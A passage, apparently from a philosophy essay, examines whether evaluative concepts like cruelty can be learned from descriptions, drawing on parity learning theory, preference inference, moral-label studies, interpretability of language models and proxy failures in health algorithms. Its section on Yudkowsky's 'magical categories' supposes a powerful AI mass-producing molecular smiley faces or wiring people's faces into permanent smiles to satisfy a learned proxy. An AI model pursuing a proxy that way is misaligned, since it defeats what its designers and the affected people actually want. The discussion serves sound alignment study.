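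A parity can easily look like disorder. In the scrambled column of the guest-list table, changing only case 7's verdict to cruel would make the cruel cases exactly those with an even number of yes answers. A parity looks even more disordered when written out as a list of ways to be cruel. In an exercise from Kanade's lecture notes, *Computational Learning Theory*, students are asked to show that with *n* relevant features the list needs at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ entries, which is 512 when all ten are relevant. Yet applying the rule only requires counting the yes answers on the relevant features and checking whether the total is even or odd.

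The learner doesn't have to memorise the cases either. If two cases differ only in whether the colleague finds out, and only one of them is cruel, then her finding out is relevant. When no two cases differ in just one feature, the learner can treat each example as an equation whose unknowns are whether each of the ten features is relevant. From the verdict, the learner can tell whether the number of relevant features present is odd or even. Ten independent equations determine all ten unknowns, and therefore the verdict on every case. If all the cases are equally common, fifteen random examples include ten independent equations about 97 per cent of the time.

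Even the most extreme holism is compatible with learning from a few examples. This has been proved for parities, but cruelty is clearly not a parity, since causing pain makes an act more likely to be cruel.

An outsider's failure to learn a parity could also be misleading. Suppose the descriptions omit one feature that the parity depends on, and that feature is present half the time regardless of the others. The verdicts will then look like coin flips to anyone who has only the descriptions, however many examples she sees. Theo could therefore fail completely even though a one-line descriptive rule fits every case.

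### Why networks find parity hard

A learner may have enough examples and still be unable to find the rule. With 100 features there are 2¹⁰⁰ parities, and by the formula 1,447 examples are enough. A computer can solve the resulting equations almost instantly. Neural networks usually learn by *gradient descent* instead, which repeatedly adjusts the connection strengths slightly in whatever direction reduces the average error.

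This method depends on nearly right rules doing better than completely wrong ones, and with parities they don't. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all cases. A network that has found 49 of 50 relevant features therefore does no better than one that has found none, and the average error gives it almost no information about how to improve.

Michael Kearns proved in the 1990s that learners that rely only on averages of this kind cannot learn parities efficiently. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states a version of the result in which such a learner needs either exponentially many averages or exponentially fine precision. The equation method avoids this limit because it uses the individual examples, but it works only if every verdict is correct, and a learner of the concept of cruelty is unlikely to have such verdicts.

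Recent work describes how the difficulty arises inside networks. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) treat error as the height of a landscape in which training moves downhill. They study a simplified kind of network that can represent parities, and prove that, under a condition on the size of its parameters, the landscape has no false valley where training could get stuck. But the landscape has a plateau around a half-learned parity, and this plateau becomes exponentially flatter as the number of features grows. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) adds that networks whose units are too few or too similar start with no slope, whichever parity they are supposed to learn.

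Networks do much better if they can work in stages. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) reports a proof by Kim and Suzuki that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can solve parities by reasoning step by step. With eight relevant features, they need only three steps. They combine the features in pairs, then the four results in pairs, and then the last two. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) includes a proof that transformers can learn parities through reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for good answers.

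Hints can also reduce the amount of training needed. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) discusses a conjecture about how many gradient descent steps certain networks need to find a few relevant features among many. For three relevant features out of a hundred, it implies on the order of 10,000 steps. Revealing one intermediate result makes the problem as easy as finding two relevant features, which would take on the order of 100 steps.

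So even if a network fails to learn a concept from descriptions, there may still be a short descriptive rule that it could not find. Furman and colleagues infer from the success of networks on practical tasks that those tasks must have some helpful structure that parities lack. If a network learned the concept of cruelty from descriptions, we could infer that cruelty has such structure too, presumably because some features would by themselves make cruelty more likely.

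### The cost of looking for a rule

A problem can take a lot of computation even without gradient descent. Stenseke illustrates this with a salad bar. If the quality of a salad were just the sum of the qualities of its ingredients, someone could taste each of 30 ingredients once and take the good ones. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious and still be horrible together. If any combination might surprise the taster like this, finding the best salad means considering all 2³⁰ − 1 combinations, which takes about 34 years at one per second. Stenseke surveys similar results for planning, strategy, logic and learning, and concludes that a perfect moral machine is impossible.

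These results mostly concern the worst case and apply to people as well as machines, so they don't show that machines must judge cruelty worse than we do. They do address the work of finding a rule that fits the examples, which the formula for the number of examples leaves out. For instance, Kanade proves that, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false, no efficient method can reliably learn rules with the form of Kirchin's three-entry list if it must state its answer in that form.

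The problem becomes manageable when the learner may state her answer in another form. The rule "*a* and *b*, or else *c* and *d*" is equivalent to "*a* or *c*, and *a* or *d*, and *b* or *c*, and *b* or *d*". If she introduces a new feature for each of these "or" pairs, the rule becomes a conjunction of new features. Conjunctions are easy to find, because she can start with every possible condition and cross out the ones that some positive example fails to meet. A three-entry list works the same way, with groups of three in place of pairs. She may need more examples, because there are more rules of the new kind.

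### Adding an evaluative feature

In that example, the learner could work out each new feature from the old ones. An evaluative feature can shorten a rule much more, but then she may not be able to work it out herself.

Suppose an act is cruel if it causes suffering that the victim did not deserve. One of the ten questions asks whether the act causes suffering, and the other nine are about the victim's conduct and circumstances. Suppose also that no simple rule connects those nine answers to whether the victim deserved to suffer. The nine answers have 2⁹ = 512 combinations, so the learner has to consider 2⁵¹² possible rules, and the formula gives 7,158 examples. That is again far more than the number of cases. Now suppose someone with good judgment answers an eleventh question, "Did the victim deserve it?" The correct rule is then a conjunction of only two conditions. There are 3¹¹ = 177,147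 conjunctions of eleven features, so 302 examples are enough.

If desert supervenes on descriptive features, the eleventh answer adds no information to a complete description of the case. It helps because the learner doesn't know how desert depends on the description. But she needs an answer for every new case, so someone has to keep providing them. She has learned what cruelty is *given* desert, which is roughly what Elstein and Hurka offer when they explain cruelty in terms of evil.

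The figures are exact, but they assume that desert is completely disorderly. Much of it seems fairly orderly. For example, people who did nothing wrong don't deserve punishment, and worse crimes usually deserve more. How many fewer examples a learner would actually need with an evaluative feature depends on how much of this order it could find without one.

### Regions in a space of cases

So far each case has been a list of answers, with no measure of how similar two cases are. *Conceptual spaces as a framework for knowledge representation* (Gärdenfors, 2004) offers one such measure by representing each thing as a point in a *conceptual space*, where similar things are close together. Colours, for example, can be arranged by hue, intensity and lightness, so that light blue is close to ice blue and far from mahogany. A concept is a region of the space, and Gärdenfors proposes that the regions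 of natural concepts are *convex*, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. For instance, every shade between two blues is blue.

This gives "shape" an almost literal meaning, and some evaluative concepts lack such a shape on some scales. Giving a child a little chocolate may be kind, while giving her none, or enough to make her sick, is unkind. On the scale of how much chocolate she gets, kindness is convex, but unkindness isn't, because the unkind amounts lie on both sides of the kind ones.

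If a learner assigns each new case to the nearest prototype, or typical case, using ordinary straight-line distance, the resulting regions are always convex. But convexity alone does not guarantee that a few examples will be enough. Suppose all the cases lie on a circle. Any selection of them can form the corners of a polygon that leaves out all the others, so any selection fits a convex concept. A learner who knows only that the concept is convex therefore has to see almost every case. Allowing her only a few prototypes does limit the number of examples she needs.

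Convexity also depends on which dimensions the space has. If cruelty is a parity of features, the cruel cases are scattered across a ten-dimensional space. But if we add an eleventh dimension for whether an odd number of the relevant features are present, a flat surface separates the cruel cases from the rest. Any concept becomes convex if one of the dimensions is membership in that concept. So a convex region is a descriptive shape only if the dimensions are descriptive.

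The philosopher Martin Peterson has proposed that five moral principles for technology are regions in a space of moral cases. The principles concern costs and benefits, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness. He and the psychologist Steven Verheyen tested this on engineering students at Texas A&M University, 392 of whom completed the survey satisfactorily. Each student read ten cases, two for each principle, and rated how similar all 45 pairs were "from a moral point of view". They averaged the students' ratings and used a statistical method to arrange the cases so that the distances between them matched the ratings as closely as possible. The two cases for each principle were close together in three dimensions, but the autonomy and fairness cases were mixed up in two.

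Individual students disagreed considerably. The average correlation between two students' ratings was below 0.3, and only 9 per cent of students matched all ten cases with the intended principles. When the researchers kept only one case for each principle, most of the arrangements fitted no better than arrangements of shuffled ratings. The main result is therefore that students, on average, saw the two cases for each principle as alike, even though the cases had little in common on the surface. The two autonomy cases, for example, were about internet censorship in China and fracking in the United States.

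But the researchers had told the students not to go by factual similarities, so the students placed each case by their own moral judgment. The results are good evidence that moral cases have some shared evaluative shape, but no evidence of a descriptive one, since a learner who has only descriptions would first have to work out where a new case belongs in the space. Software might do this for her. *Cheaper Spaces* reports that some ready-made semantic spaces, in which programs represent meanings as points, approximate people's similarity judgments at little cost. However, programs typically build such spaces from large amounts of text, so a program that placed moral cases correctly might be relying on the evaluative words in that text.

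## What machine learners are given: behaviour, labels and evaluative language

A program that relies on the evaluative words in its training text has not learned the concept of cruelty from descriptions alone. McDowell's outsider, Theo, is allowed to use only descriptions, so a machine can stand in for him only if its inputs contain no evaluations. Researchers have tried to teach values to machines using records of people's behaviour, labels for descriptive features, labels for verdicts, and ordinary text. Learners that relied on behaviour or feature labels, which look purely descriptive, also needed something the descriptions did not provide.

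### Behaviour

A system that learns from behaviour uses what people do to estimate what they want. The usual method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, looks for a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person values it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is its largest published use. Google Maps used data from 110 million trips to estimate travellers' preferences, including how travellers trade distance against traffic, hills and scenery, and its recommended routes improved by 16 to 24 per cent on a measure of quality.

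The method requires an assumption about how wants lead to actions. Travellers presumably take the routes they like, apart from the odd mistake, but in other matters people often act against their wishes. Suppose Maria buys cigarettes every Monday and throws them away every Tuesday. The natural explanation is that she wants to stop smoking and gives in to temptation on Mondays, but she may instead want to keep smoking and give in to her doctor's nagging on Tuesdays. Both explanations fit everything she does, but they attribute opposite wishes to her.

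Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is general. They divide an explanation of someone's conduct into a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which is whatever turns her wants into actions, including all her biases and weaknesses. If π is a complete account of what she would do in every situation, an explanation fits when *p*(*R*) = π. For any conduct and any reward function whatsoever, there is a planner that makes them fit. Three explanations are always available:

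- She wants to do exactly what she does, and always does what she most wants.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and always does what she least wants.
- She wants nothing, and acts as she does regardless.

A learner cannot exclude these by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Such a program needs only a short addition, which applies the planner to the reward function, to produce the person's conduct, so no fitting explanation can be much simpler than the conduct. The three on the list add almost nothing to a description of the conduct, so they are about as simple as a fitting explanation can be. Explanations that people would find reasonable usually need longer programs.

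Simplicity does not help us choose between Maria's two explanations either. If we reverse all the wants in any explanation and also reverse how the planner responds to them, the explanation predicts the same behaviour. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the original.

The missing guest-list verdicts were an easier problem, because two more observations would have shown the learner which column was correct. More observations of Maria would not help, because the two explanations make the same predictions about everything she will ever do. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* argues that no evidence can change the relative probability of two such theories, since their predictions are identical.

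Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result depends on the programming language, since in some languages the correct explanation would be the shortest. A learner that used such a language would be biased toward the correct explanation of what humans want, and perhaps children have such a bias. People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about one another that they could not have learned from observation alone.

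Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's view that no one can derive an "ought" from an "is". The comparison is loose, because what Maria wants is a fact about her, and a psychologist might find evidence of it in her brain, which the formal result does not cover. The obstacle also differs from shapelessness, since her wish to stop smoking is easy to describe without evaluative words, even though an observer cannot infer it from her conduct. Nor does the result imply that Theo would fail. He only has to predict what insiders will call tactful, and Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who can already predict everything, including those verdicts, but could still not know what the insiders value.

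Later work accepts this limit and looks for assumptions that get round it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer who watches someone still learning how to get what she wants. If he assumes only that her losses from mistakes become negligible on average, he can find out which action she prefers in each situation but not how she ranks the rest. He can find out more if he assumes that she makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes another approach, which is to study the behaviour of people whose goals the observer already knows. One team estimated how skilled drivers were by relying, sensibly, on the knowledge that hitting obstacles is undesirable, but it did not get that knowledge from the drivers' movements.

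### Labels for features and labels for violations

A designer could tell a machine which descriptive features a rule forbids and train it to detect them, instead of leaving it to infer what people value. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this reproduces people's verdicts in *Judging facts, judging norms*. They invented a dress code, a school-meals policy, a building's rules about dogs and an online forum's rules about comments. Each set of rules prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

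For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 pictures or comments. Twenty people said which of the three features each item had, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted an answer as a violation if it included any feature. Another twenty people read the code and said directly whether the item broke it. The two methods should agree, since an item breaks the code if and only if it has at least one of the features.

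People found fewer violations when they judged violations directly. The average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothes and comments. The two groups differed significantly on 37.8 per cent of the meals but only 3.5 per cent of the comments. Among the meals whose features people disagreed about most, the figure was 63 per cent. Telling the first group what the judgments were about, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the gap.

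Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge violations. Wrongly saying that a skirt breaks the dress code may get its wearer into trouble, whereas wrongly calling it short only misdescribes it. Models trained on the feature labels classed too many items as violations, and they lost about as much accuracy as they would have if 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels had been corrupted or at least half of the data discarded.

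The researchers conclude that normative judgment is a holistic process that does not divide neatly into finding facts and applying a rule, but their results support a weaker claim. They wrote the codes themselves, so "breaks the dress code" has a descriptive shape if "short skirt" has one. A learner with descriptive labels still made errors, so such errors can occur without shapelessness. When a penalty depends on the answer, people may simply require a skirt to be shorter before they call it short, much as a redwood has to be older than a bumblebee to count as old. A learner that knew where people had moved the threshold could correct for the change.

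Evaluation is also hard to keep out of the labels. One of the forum's prohibited features was obscene language, and the researchers collected labels for sugar rather than for the colour of the plate because sugar mattered under the code. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) describe a similar difficulty with "intelligence", which they regard as a thick concept. Some psychologists hope to replace it with Spearman's *g*, a statistical factor that helps explain why people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. But someone still has to decide which abilities matter and what the measurements are for, and Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that these decisions depend on values, as do the benchmarks researchers use to compare machines.

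### Verdicts as labels

A machine can also learn directly from people's verdicts. Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) presented in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, learned from 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, compiled from crowdsourced data. It could handle reversals like those in Kirchin's chocolate example. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, that killing a bear to save a child was OK, and that killing a bear to please a child was wrong. On situations it had not seen, it gave the correct judgment 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, then a leading language model.

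This was good evidence of a regularity connecting short descriptions with what people say about them. It was not a test of Theo, because Delphi started out as a language model and had already been trained on a great deal of text, including praise and blame, before it was given any labelled cases. Some of the descriptions also included evaluative terms, such as "fake news".

Ordinary text now seems to teach language models much of what Delphi learned from labels, although Jiang and colleagues had concluded from GPT-3's poor score that text from the web was not enough and that machines need explicit moral teaching. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested 14 open models on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments. Half of the models were base models, which are trained to continue text but not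 to follow instructions. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable scenario chosen at random, a typical model rated the acceptable one higher about nine times in ten, and the worst did so 73 per cent of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with Delphi's, and some of the scenarios may have been in the models' training data, since the benchmark has been public for years.

Developers still use verdicts in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare a model's outputs and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that such comparisons show only how much better one output is than another, and only for the range of outputs that people compared. So learning from these comparisons is limited in a similar but milder way to learning from behaviour, even though the comparisons are openly evaluative.

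A machine might instead learn a norm by taking part in a practice. In *NormGym* (2026), seven language-model agents each try to discover 50 norms through interaction. At each of 200 steps, another model compares the agent's current statement of the norm with the correct one. This resembles Theo's situation more than Delphi's training does, but the agents have also read human text. The test also requires written norms, so success would not show that a machine can learn a norm nobody could write down.

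### Text full of evaluations

A model that learns from human text gets evidence that Theo is not allowed to use. In that text, some people call a joke cruel because the man's father had just died, and others reply that he had asked for it. The word "cruel" also appears alongside "undeserved", "spiteful" and "merciful". The learner in the example about desert needed far fewer cases once someone else answered an evaluative question for her, and human text contains many such answers, although they are not always reliable.

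Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, argue that these models are therefore not outsiders to morality. On their theory, having a concept means having connected experiences in the right way. A child learns what fairness is by connecting the word with effort, reward and the norms around her, and a model forms comparable connections as training improves its predictions. They think text is especially suitable because people settle what their values are largely in words, but they admit that text leaves out communities whose traditions are mostly oral.

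They concede that the models have no intentions, and no surrounding world in which some things matter to them and others do not, but they think meaning requires neither. McDowell would probably disagree. On his account, people can go on using "cruel" in the same way only because they share a sense of what is funny, outrageous or forgivable. A model has been trained on descriptions of these responses, but its fluency does not show whether it has any of them itself.

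Sceptics hold that a model only predicts how people use evaluative words. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (Fourie, Ray and Manicom, 2026) provides some evidence for this. In 12,000 conversations with two small commercial models, the user revealed one of twenty professions through neutral talk about work, then asked the model how wrong an act seemed, from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 mini's average rating for breaking the law varied by 36 points depending on the profession. It rated cheating most harshly when the user seemed to be a casino pit boss.

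The wrongness of cheating does not depend on who asks about it, so the models were not just tracking wrongness. They may have been predicting what would suit the conversation. But people also adjust their opinions to the people they are with, and Fourie and colleagues compare the shifts to the flexibility of human morality. The models rated killing near the top of the scale for nearly every profession, as people presumably would. Both models answered without reasoning step by step first, so the results may not apply to models that do.

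The two views are not really opposites. Theo is an outsider partly because his evidence is restricted. A model trained on millions of insiders' evaluations has far more evidence, whether or not it shares or imagines anyone's point of view, so its success does not show that Theo could succeed. The phrase "only predicts usage" also understates what prediction requires. To predict the next line of an argument about whether a joke was cruel, a model must track what the speakers would accept as a reason, which is at least part of what Williams expected of an observer who grasps the point of a concept. But like the visitor to the village, a model may predict verdicts perfectly and still not know which acts are cruel.

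A better stand-in for Theo would be a model trained on text with every evaluative word removed, and then shown which acts insiders call cruel. The researchers would first have to decide whether "suffering", "innocent" and "painful" are evaluative, which philosophers disagree about. Removing the words might not be enough, because people tend to describe conduct differently when they disapprove of it.

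### One mechanism for several kinds of verdict

Researchers can look inside a model to see how it reaches a verdict. Liga and colleagues investigated whether language models have separate components for morality. A component that helps a model complete "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" might respond to moral content, to norms of any kind, or just to the word "morally". To distinguish these possibilities, they wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three words or word pieces. Five people who did not know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and 227 passed.

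| Kind of pair | Pairs | Example (better / worse version) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudential | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
| Aesthetic | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Epistemic | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
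| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought |

The raters gave the moral pairs an average of 2.8 out of 3 for how moral the difference was, and the prudential, etiquette, aesthetic and epistemic pairs an average of 0.2. The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had 1 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model two example sentences, one about something good and one about something bad, and then a phrase followed by "is morally" or just "is". They added up the probabilities the model assigned to 14 favourable next words, such as "good" and "acceptable", and subtracted the total for 14 unfavourable ones.

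They then examined the attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. They ran the model on the worse phrase, replaced one head's output with its output for the better phrase, and measured how much the verdict changed. They repeated this for every head to calculate each head's share of the total effect. They had already used a separate set of pairs to choose ten heads in each model that seemed to specialise in moral verdicts.

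These heads did not specialise in morality. With "morally" in the prompt, their share of the effect on moral pairs averaged 1.00 times their share on the prudential, etiquette, aesthetic and epistemic pairs across the 14 models (confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so the heads mattered slightly less for moral pairs, but the difference was within the margin the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible.

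The models' judgements also depended on these heads. With "morally" in the prompt, removing all ten reduced a model's preference for the better version of a moral pair by a median of 23 per cent, and by 28 per cent for the other four kinds of norm. On the ETHICS scenarios, removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable cases by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads. The heads mattered less when a model chose between options labelled A and B. In only about half of the models did removing them have a larger effect on that test than removing every random set. When the models only had to identify which option contained a given word, removing the heads made about as little difference as removing random ones.

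The heads' share was about a fifth larger for the four non-moral kinds of norm than for the descriptive pairs in the table, but much of this difference seems to depend on whether a phrase is about a person. All the descriptive pairs in the table were about things, so the researchers wrote 66 more about people, such as winning or losing the raffle at a village fair. Three language models, rather than the human raters, checked these and kept 58. Without "morally" in the prompt, the heads' share was the same for these pairs as for the four kinds of norm. With "morally" in the prompt, it was halfway between the shares for norms and for things. At least half of the difference therefore does not depend on whether anyone behaved well or badly.

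Liga and colleagues call the raffle and harvest pairs descriptive because they involve no judgment of conduct, but the models were judging whether something was good or bad, which is itself evaluative. The ten heads are therefore best understood as part of general machinery for evaluation, as the researchers also describe them.

The models distinguished between the standards. When completing a phrase containing "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the standard the raters had chosen in 81 to 92 per cent of cases. In seven of the eight smaller models, removing the internal signal for morality weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11 per cent and had less effect, or none, on other verdicts. The models' verdicts were also often harsher for a harm to others than for the same harm to oneself, as when a driver leaves a child's seatbelt unfastened rather than her own.

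The same heads help to recognise all the good things, but this does not show that those things have anything in common besides being good. A supermarket till handles bread, batteries and flowers in the same way because each has a price, whether or not they are otherwise alike. Liga and colleagues say they cannot yet tell exactly what a head computes. The heads might pass on an evaluation that other components have worked out from quite different features for manners and for evidence. Alternatively, they might respond to one descriptive feature, perhaps whether things go well for someone. The raffle result fits that suggestion, but on the pairs about things, such as the taste of strawberries, the heads still had about four times the share that random heads had.

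Separate mechanisms for each standard would not have settled the question either, because a model could learn several ways to detect a single pattern, just as people can recognise a friend by her face or her voice. As with Rosch's experiments, how a mechanism sorts things is at best indirect evidence of what those things have in common.

The study measured answers such as "good", "wrong" and "acceptable", which are thin terms, so it does not show that models divide thick concepts into a general evaluation and a description of the sort of thing being evaluated. The models do have shared heads for the verdict and separate information about the standard, but it is not surprising that thin verdicts on different subjects share some components. To find out how a model represents cruelty or tact, researchers would have to test those words, and the results might not apply to people.

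### Training on moral labels alone

The models that Liga and colleagues studied had learned about manners, prudence, taste and morality from the same text. Delphi's designers, by contrast, added a large collection of mainly moral judgments. Sharadin (2024), in *Morality first?*, thinks most attempts to teach machines values have put morality first in this way, and argues that this may distort what a machine learns even about morality.

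Sharadin argues that values can strengthen or weaken each other as well as compete. A joke may be funnier because its target is a terrible person, and less funny if everyone loves him. Sharadin thinks the influence can also go the other way, so that a machine cannot represent how bad a piece of mockery is without also representing how funny it is. If values only competed, a developer could teach a machine each kind separately and then teach it how to weigh them. But if value is holistic in the way Sharadin describes, a machine that learns only about morality will get some of morality wrong. He does not claim to have shown that value is holistic, but he points out that many philosophers think so and that developers who ignore the possibility are taking a risk.

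One reply is that moral labels already reflect other values. People who decide whether some mockery was cruel take into account how funny it was, so a machine that learns from their verdicts might learn to recognise humour on its own. This is plausible if funniness follows a descriptive pattern that the machine can find, though the machine would need more examples, as did the learner who had to work out desert for herself. If funniness has no such pattern, the machine cannot learn it from descriptions and moral labels, however many it has. So the in-principle limit that Sharadin describes seems to require both that values interact and that some of the omitted values are shapeless.

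Text reduces the problem because it is full of jokes and people's reactions to them, so the risk is greater in later training, when developers adjust a model with feedback about a few selected values. Sharadin notes that well-known early work of this kind aimed to make models helpful, harmless and honest, which are all arguably moral virtues.

He also says that ordinary benchmarks are badly suited to detecting the distortion, though he does not explain this at length. The likely reason is that a benchmark of moral labels can have the same gap as the training data. Suppose a machine is trained on a thousand examples of teasing in which the joke always falls flat, and it learns to label teasing as cruel. If the test cases come from the same collection, it may label them all correctly. The mistake would appear only in tests on teasing that made everyone laugh, including the person being teased.

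## Applying value concepts to cases unlike the examples

A machine that learned about cruelty only from teasing that got no laughs would do better if its designers added some teasing that made everyone laugh. But designers can add only the cases they think of. In his 2008 essay on "magical categories", Yudkowsky argues that people haven't imagined most of the borderline cases a very powerful machine would encounter. He thinks the examples people can provide of a concept like goodness don't determine how to judge those cases.

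Yudkowsky's main example is a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard to train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then make more intelligent machines value whatever the simple ones had learned to recognise. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligent machine built this way might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that such a machine would recognise expressions better than people do, so a microscopic picture of a face would never fool it.

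Yudkowsky answers that noticing a difference between two things is much easier than knowing whether both belong under a concept. A machine can tell a smiling child from a molecular smiley face just by comparing the images. But if its training examples were smiles, frowns, cats and boats, then "smiles on living human faces", "anything shaped like a smiling face" and a vast number of other rules would all fit the labels. Nothing in the labels excludes the molecular face, which Hibbard thinks obviously doesn't count.

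More examples of the same sort would not help, because having enough examples guarantees a learner's accuracy only on new cases from the same source. Suppose a learner misjudges every case of a certain kind, and one training case in a thousand is of that kind. These mistakes add only a tenth of a percentage point to its error rate, so its designers may never notice them. If half of all cases later belong to that kind, the learner will be wrong at least half the time. In Yudkowsky's example, the machine would cause this change itself. While it was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing people, but once it was powerful, it could mass-produce whatever was easiest to make that its rule counted as a smile.

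### Going wrong about a concept that has a shape

Yudkowsky also retells a story, which he admits may not be true, about a neural network trained to detect camouflaged tanks. It learned to sort photographs with tanks from photographs without them, and then sorted a hundred new photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The photographers had taken all the pictures of tanks on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

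Tanks have a common descriptive feature if anything does, so a learner can fail in this way even when the concept isn't shapeless. Smiles probably have one too, since adding "on the face of a living person" is enough to exclude the molecular faces. Each learner only needed examples in which one feature appeared without the other, such as a tank in sunshine.

Yudkowsky thinks there is a further difficulty with concepts that people develop because of what they value. Someone who refuses to count molecular faces as smiles is thinking about what she wants the machine to produce. If she were sorting paintings, she would count the Mona Lisa as smiling, although it is only paint. Yudkowsky calls the concept she uses for the machine an "unnatural category", because its boundary depends on her complicated values, some of which may never have affected how she labelled the examples.

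Yudkowsky illustrates this with Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose doctors believed she was permanently unconscious. Her husband wanted to end her life support, and her parents fought him in court for years until doctors removed her feeding tube in 2005. Yudkowsky argues that a machine that had learned to tell living people from dead ones using pictures from ancient Greece could not work out from those pictures whether ending Schiavo's life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was kept on life support with such severe brain damage, so nobody labelling the pictures would have had to decide whether breathing or consciousness mattered more.

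This is a good argument, but it doesn't require shapelessness either. Suppose that ending someone's life support is murder only if she could become conscious again, which is a short descriptive rule. The machine still couldn't learn this rule from the pictures if everyone in them who was breathing could become conscious again. Conversely, a learner might do well with a shapeless concept, as with the three-entry list of kind acts, as long as new cases resembled old ones.

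The argument also covers only learning from labels, and people can provide more than labels. An ancient Greek could have explained that death is bad because the dead no longer enjoy wine or see their children grow up. A learner who had this explanation and the pictures would have some evidence about Schiavo, but not enough to settle the matter, since the same Greek might also have thought that only the gods should decide when a life ends. Yudkowsky concludes that designers have to go beyond labelled examples, although he doesn't think written definitions would be enough.

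### Health-care costs and medical need

Hibbard was using smiles as a *proxy* for happiness, meaning something easier to detect that usually accompanies it. Even a perfect concept of a human smile would therefore not have captured what he wanted. Yudkowsky points out that a powerful machine could satisfy that concept by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles.

Proxies can also fail in ordinary circumstances. American health systems use algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used algorithm of this kind. The algorithm gives each patient a "risk score" that predicts how much their care will cost over the next year. Cost seems a reasonable proxy for patients' needs, because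 sicker patients generally need and receive more care.

The researchers examined the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital's system automatically selected patients for the programme if they scored at or above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. If equally sick patients had had equal chances of selection, the Black share of those selected would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

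The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs accurately for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. When people do not get care they need, their costs do not reflect that need, so an accurate prediction of cost will underestimate it.

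The researchers then trained three new algorithms in the same way, changing only what each predicted. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the algorithm predicts | These patients' share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Proportion who are Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
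| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The algorithms differ only moderately on the usual measures of accuracy, but the proportion of Black patients nearly doubles. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a label that combined health with cost, the number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients fell by 84 per cent.

This case differs from Yudkowsky's because the patients the algorithm misjudged were already in the data. More data of the same kind would only have improved its predictions of cost. The researchers found the problem by comparing its scores with other measures of health, which they chose because they knew what the programme was for.

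"Medical need" is arguably evaluative, because saying that someone needs care comes close to saying that she ought to get it. But the failure of one proxy, or even several, does not show that need is shapeless. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since it counts mild and severe illnesses equally, yet it matched need better than cost did. Perhaps some longer description would match need exactly.

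### Whether capable learners converge

Yudkowsky assumes that a capable learner might easily group things differently than people do. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, thinks this is less likely. According to his *natural abstractions hypothesis*, some ways of summarising the world are so much more useful than others that a wide range of learners will end up with roughly the same ones.

Trees are a good example. Someone who has never seen an oak can learn a lot about other oaks by examining one. But once she knows what oaks are like in general, the details of one tell her almost nothing more about another oak in a distant forest. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the details of two such oaks and *s* is the general information about oaks, then roughly

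P(*x*₁, *x*₂ | *s*) = P(*x*₁ | *s*) × P(*x*₂ | *s*).

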